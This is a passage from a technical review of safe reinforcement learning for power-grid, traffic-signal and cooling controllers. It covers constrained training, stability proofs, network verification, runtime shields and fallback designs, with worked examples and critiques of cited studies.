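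$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left[J_C(\pi) - d\right], \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training adjusts the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ in the direction that reduces it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[J_C(\pi) - d]\big)$$

The multiplier is therefore a penalty weight that adjusts itself. Suppose the limit is an undiscounted average of one overloaded minute a day, $\lambda$ starts at 2, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. A policy that averages six minutes raises $\lambda$ to 2.5. If the heavier penalty brings the average down to three minutes, $\lambda$ rises to 2.7. If the average then falls to half a minute, $\lambda$ drops to 2.65.

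The multiplier responds to what the policy has already done, so it can overshoot, and the policy can swing back and forth across the limit. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) calls one family of these methods brittle because the multiplier's learning rate needs extensive tuning. The paper's own method adds a classifier and "recourse" policies that steer exploration away from violations, but it still had a small average constraint cost of about 0.002 per unit.

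Setting the cost limit $d$ to zero doesn't solve the problem. The cost can't be negative, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ can never fall, and it may grow until the penalty far outweighs the reward. Violations also become rare as the policy improves, so there are few to learn from, as Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*.

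### Why an average is a weak promise

A limit that averages one overloaded minute a day allows a policy to overload a line for 500 minutes (more than eight hours) on one day in 500, as long as it never overloads the line otherwise. Protective relays may disconnect the line long before the 500 minutes are over. The limit implies only that overloads of 500 minutes or more happen at most one day in 500, which is exactly how often this policy causes them. Testing could easily miss the problem, since a year of operation has a 48% chance of containing no such day.

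Discounting weakens the limit further. With five-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, an overload 24 hours from now counts less than 6% as much as an immediate one.

Su and colleagues describe two stricter kinds of constraint. A probabilistic constraint might limit overload to five minutes on 99.9% of days. That excludes the policy above, which fails on 0.2% of days, but it doesn't limit how bad the overload can be on the remaining 0.1%. An instantaneous constraint must hold at every step, as most power-system limits must. However, setting a stricter constraint doesn't guarantee that training will satisfy it. Lagrangian relaxation also turns instantaneous limits into penalties, so Su and colleagues classify it as a soft method.

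Hao and colleagues replace the expected cost with a measure of how soon the policy will break a limit. In its simplest form, the measure is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 100 steps away scores 0.37, one 10 steps away scores 0.90, and a state from which the policy never breaks a limit scores 0. The score therefore signals a violation during training well before it occurs. Hao and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic system and policy, a score of zero means the policy stays within its limits forever.

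They also prove that each update can improve both reward and safety when the two conflict, provided that the computer knows the exact direction of improvement. In practice it has to estimate both the score and the direction from samples, so neither proof fully covers a trained policy. In a simulated emergency-braking problem, their policy broke no limits from any starting state they evaluated and came within about 1% of the best possible performance. They didn't test it on a road network or power grid.

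### The East China frequency study

A 2022 study from East China shows how far training with a Lagrangian falls short of guaranteeing safety. The region imports power over long high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) lines. When one fails, supply drops below demand and the grid's frequency falls. Under the existing scheme, five provincial systems make up the shortfall in preset proportions, which often overloads the lines between them.

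In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a version of SAC to divide the shortfall among power plants. The cost function counted overloaded lines. Their grid model had 4,463 buses, and they built 120,000 snapshots from operating data for May to August 2021, with random changes in demand and failures on two HVDC lines. They trained five agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on 20,000 snapshots.

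All five agents fixed the frequency in all 20,000 cases. Two of them also left no overloads, while the other three left lines overloaded in 16, 68 and 86 cases. A baseline that divided the shortfall in proportion to each generator's spare capacity left at least one overload in every case. This baseline may be a weak one, because it made only one adjustment, whereas operators currently repeat theirs until the flows are acceptable.

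The paper's conclusion refers to "guaranteed satisfaction of system operational constraints", but its own results contradict this. The number of failures varied with the random seed, even with the same constraint, data and training method. Even the two perfect scores don't prove a guarantee, because by the rule of three, 20,000 independent cases without a failure exclude only failure rates above about one in 6,700. The cases also weren't fully independent, since they came from one summer and two HVDC lines.

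Zhou and colleagues recommend training several agents, choosing the best, and having more than one propose an action so that operators can compare or check the proposals. The chosen agent would then need a fresh test, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

### Policies with a proof of stability

Some policies are structured so that one kind of failure is impossible, however training turns out. The clearest example is voltage control on local distribution grids. Solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which can raise or lower the local voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that delivers no net energy). Each inverter measures the voltage and corrects it, but if the corrections are too strong, the voltage swings back and forth, as with the two controllers on one street described earlier.

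For a single inverter, let $v_t$ be the voltage's deviation from its target in per cent, $u(v_t)$ the inverter's correction, and $x$ the effect of one unit of correction:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - x\,u(v_t)$$

Suppose $x = 0.5$, the voltage starts 4% too high, and the correction is $k$ times the deviation. With $k = 3$, the deviation goes from 4% to −2%, 1% and −0.5%, shrinking toward zero. With $k = 5$, it goes from 4% to −6%, 9% and −13.5%, and keeps growing. The deviation shrinks only if $k$ is below $2/x = 4$.

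A neural network's response is usually a curve, so no single value of $k$ describes it. A Lyapunov function can cover all suitable curves at once. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, so the system must settle at the target. Here $V = v^2$ works. If the curve passes through zero and its slope always stays between 0 and 4, then every deviation $v$ has some $m$ between 0 and 4 for which $u(v) = mv$. Each step multiplies $V$ by $(1 - 0.5m)^2$, which is always less than 1.

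Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, extend this idea to a whole network, where each correction also moves the neighbours' voltages. A matrix $X$ describes these effects. They calculate a maximum slope $k_i$ for each inverter so that

$$0 \prec \mathrm{diag}(k_1, \dots, k_N) \prec 2X^{-1}$$

which is the matrix version of $k < 2/x$. They then build each neural network so that no choice of weights can give a slope outside its range. Reinforcement learning is free to pick any curve within it.

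In simulations of a standard 33-bus grid, training without the restriction produced an unstable controller with very large voltage swings. The restricted controllers were stable, and their average cost was 18% lower than the best linear response's. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) also found that training without a stability condition could produce unstable frequency controllers.

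The proof covers every permitted curve rather than one set of weights, so it still holds after further learning within the restricted form. In the single-inverter example, $V$ shrinks at each step whichever permitted curve the inverter uses, so the curve could change between steps. The proof is therefore an exception to the problem of safety evidence no longer applying after each update.

But the proof may no longer hold if the grid changes. If an operator reroutes power and $x$ doubles from 0.5 to 1, the maximum slope falls from 4 to 2. A previously stable inverter with a slope of 3 then doubles the deviation at every step. Someone has to recalculate the limits whenever the network changes, and Cui and colleagues assume that $X$ is known.

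Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, prove stability for inverters that share measurements. Only their combined response has to satisfy the condition, so an individual inverter has more freedom. At each step, an inverter moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards the network's output. If $L$ is the steepest response of the combined controller, the proof requires

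$$\epsilon < \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{1 + L^2\lVert X\rVert^2}\right\}$$

When $L\lVert X\rVert = 3$, for example, each step can cover less than a fifth of the distance. (They trained their controllers by imitating an optimiser, but the proof doesn't depend on the training method.)

Their proof uses a simplified linear model of a tree-shaped grid and assumes that demand and solar output stay constant while the voltage settles. For the real, nonlinear grid, the proof shows stability only near the final operating point, and they do not determine how near. Cui and colleagues' 2025 forecast-based design removes the assumption of constant load.

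A stable voltage can also settle outside its limits. If strong sunshine raises the voltage by 8% and the inverters can remove only 2%, it may settle 6% too high, outside the usual 5% band, even though the stability proof still holds. Su and colleagues add that Lyapunov functions are hard to find for unfamiliar systems or those with several complex constraints. The method therefore suits voltage and frequency control much better than decisions about which substations to reconfigure.

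### Verifying a trained network

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network's outputs stay within a limit for every input in a chosen range. Testing can't do this, because even a small range contains infinitely many inputs.

Suppose a tiny network takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs $\max(0, x) - x$, which must not exceed 1.5. A simple verifier bounds each term separately. Both $\max(0, x)$ and $-x$ are at most 1, so the verifier can only show that the output is at most 2, which doesn't prove the limit. It then splits the range in half. For $x$ from −1 to 0, $\max(0, x)$ is zero and $-x$ is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. For $x$ from 0 to 1, $\max(0, x)$ is at most 1 and $-x$ is at most zero, so the output is again at most 1, and the limit holds for the whole range.

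*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that works on this principle but uses sloping lines to get tighter bounds. The verifier can process tens of thousands of subranges at once on a graphics processor. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown" if time runs out. It can also analyse a controller together with a model of the equipment, for instance to check that a Lyapunov function decreases at every state in a region. Such a proof covers the closed loop, but its accuracy depends on how well the model describes the equipment.

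The main obstacle is scale. A typical unit in these networks is either on or off, so 750 units have up to $2^{750}$ on-off combinations. Older exact methods search these combinations with general-purpose solvers and become impractical for large networks. Faster methods rely on approximate bounds, which may be too loose to be useful.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, show how loose they can be. They trained networks to imitate software that finds the cheapest safe way to run a grid. These networks aren't reinforcement learning policies, but verifying them raises the same difficulties. For one type of network, which predicts the voltage at every bus, they compared ordinary training with training that penalised the verifier's worst-case bound. They then bounded the violations for all demand levels between 60% and 100% of nominal. The results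 show how far a voltage could go beyond its limit, in per unit:

| Grid | Worst in 5,000 tests, special training | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

A bound of 53 times the design voltage reflects the verifier's imprecision more than the network's behavior. Special training reduced the bound to 0.35 times the design voltage, but on a 345-kilovolt line that would still allow a voltage about 120 kilovolts beyond the limit. The true worst case for the trained network lies between the 0.05 found in tests and the proven 0.35. More computing time might have narrowed this gap, since the verifier's search stopped after 300 seconds on the two larger grids.

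In the paper's abstract, "successfully verify all operational constraints" means that the verifier calculated a bound for every constraint. Most of those bounds still allow violations, but some proofs were complete. On the 57-bus grid, for example, the specially trained network never predicts an overloaded line for any demand in the range. On the largest grid, the special training took 42% longer and made the network's predictions match the demand at individual buses less closely.

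Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that choose only the generators' setpoints, as the Jiangsu agent did. The verifier could bound those setpoints but not the resulting line flows or the voltages elsewhere, because a separate power-flow program calculates those flows and voltages by repeated approximation. This is a serious limitation because the main purpose of learned grid control is often to prevent overloads. The proofs also cover only changes in demand, so a different grid layout, such as one after an outage, would need its own proof.

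### Accepting a new policy only if the data support it

Safe policy improvement offers a weaker guarantee, that a new policy is no worse on average than the old one. Engineers accept the new policy only if they can show this from the old policy's records with a stated level of confidence.

The records contain the old policy's choices, so the calculation gives more weight to the choices that the new policy would make more often. If $G_i$ is the total reward in the $i$-th of $n$ recorded periods, the estimate for the new policy is

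$$\hat{J}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose each period contains one decision, and the old policy chose colder water 10% of the time while the new one would choose it 50% of the time. Each record with colder water gets a weight of 5, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.56. If the new policy's estimated saving is 15 kW with a margin of error of 9 kW, it saves at least 6 kW at the chosen confidence level. If the old policy saves 3 kW, the engineers accept the new one. With the same estimate but a quarter as much data, the margin is about 18 kW and they keep the old policy.

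This rule works well for periodic retraining, but it needs a lot of data when decisions affect one another over a long period. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to make each recorded choice, that day's weight is $1.1^{288}$, or more than 800 billion, which far outweighs every other day in the records.

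The old policy must also have tried the actions that the new one prefers, which rules out records like those from BCOOLER's old rules. One variant of the method makes the new policy copy the old one wherever there are too few records. This is safer, but it prevents improvement in those situations.

Passing the test shows only that the average is probably no worse, assuming future conditions resemble the records. Engineers can apply the same test to violations, with the same limitation. Repeated updates also give worse policies more chances to pass. At 95% confidence, each has up to a 5% chance, so if all 52 weekly candidates in a year were worse than the policy in service, two or three could get through.

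## Checks and backup controllers that act at run time

Engineers can also treat the policy as untrusted and put a simpler component, called a runtime filter, between it and the equipment. The filter checks each proposed action and passes, changes or rejects it. Engineers then don't have to prove anything about a neural network, and their evidence about the filter stays valid when they update the policy. The guards on I-24 and the limits in Google's cooling software work this way, as did older equipment long before anyone used learned controllers.

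### Protection that predates learning

An American signal cabinet contains a conflict monitor, a separate device that measures the voltage on the wires feeding the lamps. It compares the lit signals with a list of permitted combinations that a technician has set. If conflicting movements both show green for about half a second, it disconnects the controller and puts the junction on flashing lights until someone resets the monitor. It does this whether the cause is a bad policy, a programming error or a short circuit.

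Protective relays do a similar job on power grids. Each one measures current and voltage at a piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. Most need no instruction from the control room and no model of the wider grid.

Both devices act only after something has gone wrong, and their response is disruptive. A junction with flashing signals carries less traffic, and when a line is disconnected, its power shifts to neighbouring lines. In the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, relays disconnected heavily loaded lines that had no fault, which helped the outage spread. Both devices also cover few dangers. For example, a conflict monitor doesn't react if a side street waits ten minutes for a green. A check that steps in earlier or covers more dangers has to predict what an action will do.

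### Shields

A shield is a filter that software derives in advance from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never fill up completely or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

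Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres before it can close again, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres. For a similar reason, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. A check that covered only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

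The software finds these rules by treating control as a game. An imaginary opponent controls whatever is uncertain, in this case the flows, and tries to break the safety rule. The shield blocks every action that would let the opponent force a violation. The tank game has 602 states, and the software solves it in under a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given the model, the shield prevents all violations and blocks only the actions it must.

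A shield can act before the policy and give it a list of permitted actions, as the I-24 mask does, or act after it and replace unsafe actions. The second arrangement also works with a policy already in service.

The proof covers only systems that behave as the model allows. If the real system does something outside the model, the method counts the game as won, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. For example, a leak of 3 litres a second could empty the tank even if the shield worked as designed. Su and colleagues add that separating safe actions from unsafe ones takes detailed knowledge of the system, which limits the method on complex grids.

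### Moving to the nearest safe action

When an action is a number, such as a temperature or an amount of reactive power, a filter can correct it instead of rejecting it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe the usual method, which replaces the requested action $u$ with the closest safe one:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde{u}} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{u} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x, \tilde{u}) \le 0$$

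The function $s$ encodes the limits, given the current state $x$.

Suppose a voltage is at 1.04 per unit and its limit is 1.05. The filter's model says that each unit of reactive power raises the voltage by 0.02. A policy requests 1 unit, which would take the voltage to 1.06, so the filter cuts the request to 0.5. The result depends on whether the model is right:

| Effect per unit in the model | True effect per unit | Units allowed | Resulting voltage |
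|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.050 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.055 (over the limit) |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1.050 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1.047 |

Designing for the stronger effect keeps the voltage within its limit in both cases, but it allows a third less action than it could when the effect is really 0.02. A sensor error can do as much harm as a model error. If the true voltage is 1.045 and the sensor reads 1.04, allowing 0.5 units again raises the voltage to 1.055, even if the model is correct.

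Two filters that act at the same moment can also overshoot together, like the two learned controllers on one street described earlier. A joint filter avoids this, but it needs every controller's proposed action before it can check any of them. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report that a joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between decisions. The number of constraints grew with the square of the number of robots.

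How far ahead the filter checks depends on how its designers define safety. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that some designs try only to prevent a violation at the next step, as in the voltage example. Markgraf and colleagues count an action as safe only if later actions could keep the system within its limits from then on. Predictive safety filters check this at every step by searching for a sequence of actions that ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. They then carry out only the first action. This search takes more computation during operation than most other filters need.

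### Control barrier functions

Another way to look ahead is to restrict how quickly the system may approach a limit. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the system is safely inside its limits, zero at the boundary and negative outside. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, $h$ is a control barrier function if every state has an available action $u$ that satisfies

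$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies this condition.

For the voltage, the margin is $h = 1.05 - V$. Suppose $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ per second. At 1.04 the margin is 0.01, so the voltage may rise by at most 0.005 a second. At 1.049 it may rise by only 0.0005 a second, and at 1.05 it may not rise at all. A voltage that starts within the limit therefore stays within it, a property called forward invariance. If something pushes the voltage to 1.06, the margin is −0.01 and the voltage must fall by at least 0.005 a second, which brings it back towards the limit.

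Disturbances weaken the guarantee, but *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that the system still stays within a somewhat larger set than the original one. In the example, if an effect missing from the model raises the voltage by up to 0.002 a second, the margin can fall to $-0.002/0.5 = -0.004$, so the voltage can reach 1.054. Engineers who can reliably bound the error can compensate by setting the filter's limit at 1.046.

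The condition is useful only if the equipment is strong enough to meet it. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, a robot's momentum could carry it towards an obstacle too fast for it to brake in time. Their filter therefore allowed violations at a penalty in such cases, so the limit was no longer hard. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that filters of this kind can also keep a system safe but leave it stuck in a state its designers didn't intend.

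### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex design lets the learned controller run the equipment, without adjusting its individual actions, until a decision module hands control to a simpler fallback controller with a safety proof. The module has to switch while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks this region by the furthest the system could move in one step. If the fallback can handle any voltage up to 1.048 and the voltage can rise by at most 0.003 per step, the module switches at 1.045.

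In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested a less cautious rule on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A reinforcement learning policy controlled the voltage of the solar inverter, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a standard droop controller, which adjusts voltage in proportion to the load. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the module predicted the effect of the policy's action with a polynomial formula, allowed for the formula's largest possible error, and switched to the droop controller if the next state might be unrecoverable. They prove that a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe under this rule.

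In 100 ordinary runs on each of three versions of the microgrid, the learned controller brought the voltage to its target in an average of 68 to 81 milliseconds, compared with 102 to 116 for the fallback. The module never had to switch to the fallback in these runs. To test the timing of the switch, Damare and colleagues substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage. The module switched to the fallback about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded its limit, so little of the permitted range went unused.

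An attack algorithm also searched for states where the policy would cause a violation. From 100,000 starting states, it found eight on one version of the microgrid, six on another and five on the third. With the fallback in place, none of these states led to a violation.

The policy also retrained itself while the fallback was in control. When the fallback kept control a little longer, the retrained policies handled all of these states correctly without help, but with the shortest periods, some states still caused violations. As with the stable voltage controllers described earlier, retraining doesn't weaken the safety proof, which here covers anything the network might propose.

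The proof assumes an accurate model, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and uncertain behaviour to future work. Their model's voltages differed from those of the detailed simulator by at most about 0.2%, but a model of a real neighbourhood grid could easily be less accurate. Three steps also last less than a hundredth of a second.

Simplex also needs a backup controller that can handle the conditions when it takes over. Cooling plants can use their old control rules, but it is less clear what trusted controller a transmission grid could use after a major outage.

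### A grid controller that simulates each action first

Malik's 2026 design filters a policy's actions in Grid2Op, the simulator from the power-network competitions. The policy, trained with PPO, can either do nothing or disconnect one line. Before each action, a shield simulates the next step. If any line would exceed 98% of its thermal limit, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing. Malik calls the design hierarchical because the policy makes the strategic choice and a separate layer decides whether to allow it.

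Malik trained the policies on the 14-substation grid and tested them for up to 200 steps there, with and without a forced line outage. A further test used a larger grid with 59 lines, without retraining. The peak loading is the highest on any line in an episode, averaged over episodes:

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, no outage | Ordinary policy | 164 | 92% | none |
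| | Ordinary policy with shield | 188 | 89% | not given |
| | Random safe actions | 102 | 96% | not given |
| Small grid, forced outage | Ordinary policy | 50 | 121% | none |
| | Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Ordinary policy | 200 | 88% | none |
| | Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical policy | 200 | 98% | none |
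| | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, the ordinary policy survived three times as long with the shield as without it. With the shield on, it still let a line reach 114% of its limit on average. Random safe actions did worse than an unshielded policy even without an outage. These results contradict Malik's claim that the design enforces safety "independent of policy quality or training distribution".

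The fallback is probably part of the reason, because a line may already be overloaded after an outage and doing nothing leaves it that way. The veto rule can even make things worse by blocking actions that would help. If a line is loaded to 114% and the policy proposes an action that would bring it down to 99%, the shield rejects the action for exceeding 98% and the line stays at 114%. Choosing the action with the lowest predicted loading, as many competition entries did, would avoid this.

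Another weakness is that a shield may check only one step ahead. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, share 150 MW. Disconnecting one leaves 75 MW on each of the others, which passes the check. If a fault then removes a second line, the last one carries all 150 MW. A shield that tested for N-1 security would have blocked the disconnection.

The hierarchical policy did very well after outages, but we can't credit much of this to the shield, which intervened about once in every four episodes. Malik didn't report how the same policy performed after an outage without the shield, so the test doesn't separate the shield's contribution from the policy's.

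The transfer test on the larger grid was too easy to show whether the hierarchy or the shield matters. All four controllers survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy with no protection, whose peak loading was almost the same as the full system's. In another transfer test, on a different unfamiliar grid, the full system survived an average of 190 steps, so at least one episode ended early. Malik recommends looking several steps ahead in future versions, and notes that a real control room would need a fast, reliable model to do the checking.

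### A data-centre controller with a digital twin

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, describe a more elaborate version of the same idea in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*. Their check relies on a digital twin, a simulation of the data centre that software keeps adjusting to match new sensor readings. One loop connects the real data centre to the twin, and the other connects the twin to a collection of learned policies.

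Engineers first train many policies in the twin and store the good ones. During operation, the system follows these steps:

1. It updates the twin with the latest sensor data.
2. Stored policies propose actions, and the twin simulates each one.
3. The software moves any unsafe action to the nearest safe one and selects the best candidate.
4. An engineer can approve the action, change it or switch to a conservative backup policy.
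5. The system sends the action to the plant.

In the case study, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than standard control rules and kept the servers' incoming air between 18 and 27°C throughout. A policy that controlled only the air-handling units saved 3.08%. These results come from the calibrated twin, although the abstract describes case studies on a real cooling system. Zhang and colleagues list tests in a range of real data centres as future work.

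Training, checking and scoring the policies therefore all relied on the same twin. If the twin underestimates how much a room warms when the fans slow down, the policy learns to slow them too much, the safety check passes the action, and the score shows no violation. Picking the best of many simulated candidates makes this worse, because it favours actions that happen to perform better in the twin than in reality.

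The twin was fairly accurate on the quantities that Zhang and colleagues report, with average errors of 0.5% to 2.9%. But they don't report errors for the temperature or humidity of the air entering the servers, which are the quantities with safety limits. The average error for the cooling plant's total power was 1.86%, nearly half the claimed saving, although some of that error would cancel out because the twin simulated both controllers.

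The optional human check could catch mistakes that the twin can't, but only if people keep doing it. Google's operators found similar manual work too much effort. A practical compromise would be to ask for approval only when a proposal is unusual or the twin's recent predictions have been poor.

### Whether a filter makes the policy's quality irrelevant

Even with a terrible policy, the filter would keep the system safe, though performance would be poor, if it had a correct model, reliable sensors, a complete list of constraints and a safe action available in every situation. Real systems rarely meet all these conditions, and the policy affects how often the unmet ones compromise safety.

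The reward often pushes a policy toward the limit that the filter enforces. If higher voltage earns more reward, the policy will keep choosing actions that would exceed the limit, and the filter will keep reducing them so that the predicted voltage is exactly at the limit. Whenever the prediction is lower than the actual voltage, the limit is then violated. The same error would rarely cause a violation under a policy that normally keeps the voltage near 1.00.

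The same sensor fault can disable a filter and give the policy wrong data. A dead detector on a side street registers no cars, so the timer for a rule that limits waiting time never starts. The conflict monitor avoids this shared failure by measuring the lamp circuits directly instead of relying on the controller's report of which lights are on. Runtime filters would be more trustworthy if they also had some sensors of their own.

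A filter that perfectly predicts the result of an action may still lack a good alternative to it. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter with an exact simulator on robot policies. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and task set, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, the share rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. In another, it rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of the episodes were still unsafe even with no model error. Unlike a good policy, a filter that acts at the last moment can't avoid situations in which every remaining option is bad.

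Constraints are also easy to leave out, as Müller and Sabatelli found when a maximum green time failed to protect the side street. A filter that checks only voltage will permit an action that overloads a line. Training makes such gaps more dangerous because a policy will learn to exploit a gap that earns it reward, and a more capable learner may find more of them.

Runtime filters are still worth having. A modest filter prevented many failures in Malik's outage tests, and its rules are much easier to inspect than a network's weights. But operators should test the policy both with and without the filter to learn how many failures the filter prevents.

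### Caution, overrides and dependence

Filters can reduce performance by an amount that depends on how cautious they are. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually do as well as any safe policy, provided the filter prevents every violation and blocks nothing else. Filtering therefore doesn't have to reduce performance in the long run. The loss comes from margins for uncertainty, like the one that cut 0.5 units to 0.33, and engineers can reduce it by measuring the system better.

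Frequent overrides can make a system jerk back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe this as chattering, in which a controller keeps trying to cross a limit and the filter keeps stopping it. On a grid or in a cooling plant, this could wear out switches and valves. In their test with a small drone, a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately than one trained without it, which followed its path poorly once the filter was on.

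The override rate is also a useful warning signal. A high rate, as in the eastbound rush on I-24, means that hand-written rules are making many of the control decisions. A sudden rise suggests that a sensor has failed or that the system no longer matches the conditions the policy was trained on. A low rate is reassuring only if the filter's model and sensors are sound.

Another risk is that a policy trained behind a filter can learn to make unsafe requests. In the voltage example, requests for 0.5, 1 and 5 units all result in 0.5 units and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the safe request. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The policy can drift towards requesting 5 units, which is harmless while the filter is on. Without the filter, that request would raise the voltage from 1.04 to 1.14.

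Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots with SAC behind a collision filter and found that the robots crashed in 98% of episodes when the filter was removed. The filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe actions and kept the robots away from near-collisions, so they had no experience of escaping one.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \beta\,\lVert u - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

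With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 20.25 for a request of 5 units and zero for a request of 0.5. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this form of penalty worked best in their experiments, but they caution that it doesn't guarantee safe requests. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise conclude that a shield that corrects a policy's choices has to stay on after training, even if the policy was penalized for unsafe choices during training.

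Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies only on actions the filter had allowed, and also trained them to imitate the filter's outputs in artificial near-collisions. Robots that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter. By the rule of three, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 600 episodes. When the robots observed the whole scene instead, those trained with the same method collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the hardest setting. The method is a promising way to make a policy less dependent on its filter, but these results don't justify removing the filter from a power grid.

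Changing a filter can be risky too. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical to its method, because the policy learns to work with that filter's interventions. If engineers relax a limit after deployment, requests that the filter used to reduce may reach the equipment in full. Engineers should therefore retest the policy after any change to its filter. If the filter fails or needs maintenance, control should pass to the fallback controller, because the policy may never have learned to operate safely alone.

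## Testing, updating and regulating learned controllers

An operator with a trained policy and a runtime filter still has to decide when to connect them to real equipment and how to replace the policy later. Operators usually hand control to a policy in stages, because each stage can expose faults that the previous one could not.

### From the simulator to full operation

| Stage | What the policy controls | Faults this stage can reveal |
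|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated equipment | Bad decisions in situations the designers thought of |
| Hardware test | A real controller with simulated traffic or power flows | Late, refused or mistranslated commands |
| Open loop | Nothing, although it receives live data | Bad sensors, and situations missing from the simulator |
| Limited closed loop | A few devices for short periods, with staff watching | Effects of the policy's own actions |
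| Full operation | All the equipment, day and night | Rare events and slow changes |

Engineers can start inspecting a policy in the simulator. Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, trained cooling policies on a digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system and provided a way to turn them into decision trees. An engineer can read a small tree branch by branch, which isn't possible with a network's weights. But the tree only approximates the network, so checking it proves little about the deployed controller unless the tree itself is deployed.

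*Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a careful trial of limited closed-loop control in Chattanooga, Tennessee, although it used model predictive control rather than a learned policy. The software ran four signals for two hours around midday on four days in June 2021 and changed only how each signal divided its green time. Every few minutes, it calculated new timings from the last five minutes of data, checked that they were valid for the signal controllers, and sent them.

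City engineers and researchers watched the traffic through cameras, including one on an off-ramp where a long queue could have reached the highway. A dashboard displayed the sensor data the algorithm was using, so staff could notice if it didn't match the traffic on the street. When the experiment ended, the software restored the old signal timings.

Eight hours of operation can't show that serious failures are rare, but preparing for those hours exposed problems with the data. Wang and colleagues compared the number of vehicles each camera detector counted with the share of time it was occupied. These two numbers follow a regular pattern when a detector works, but those from some detectors didn't. Where no detector was good enough, the team used a fixed value based on past observations.

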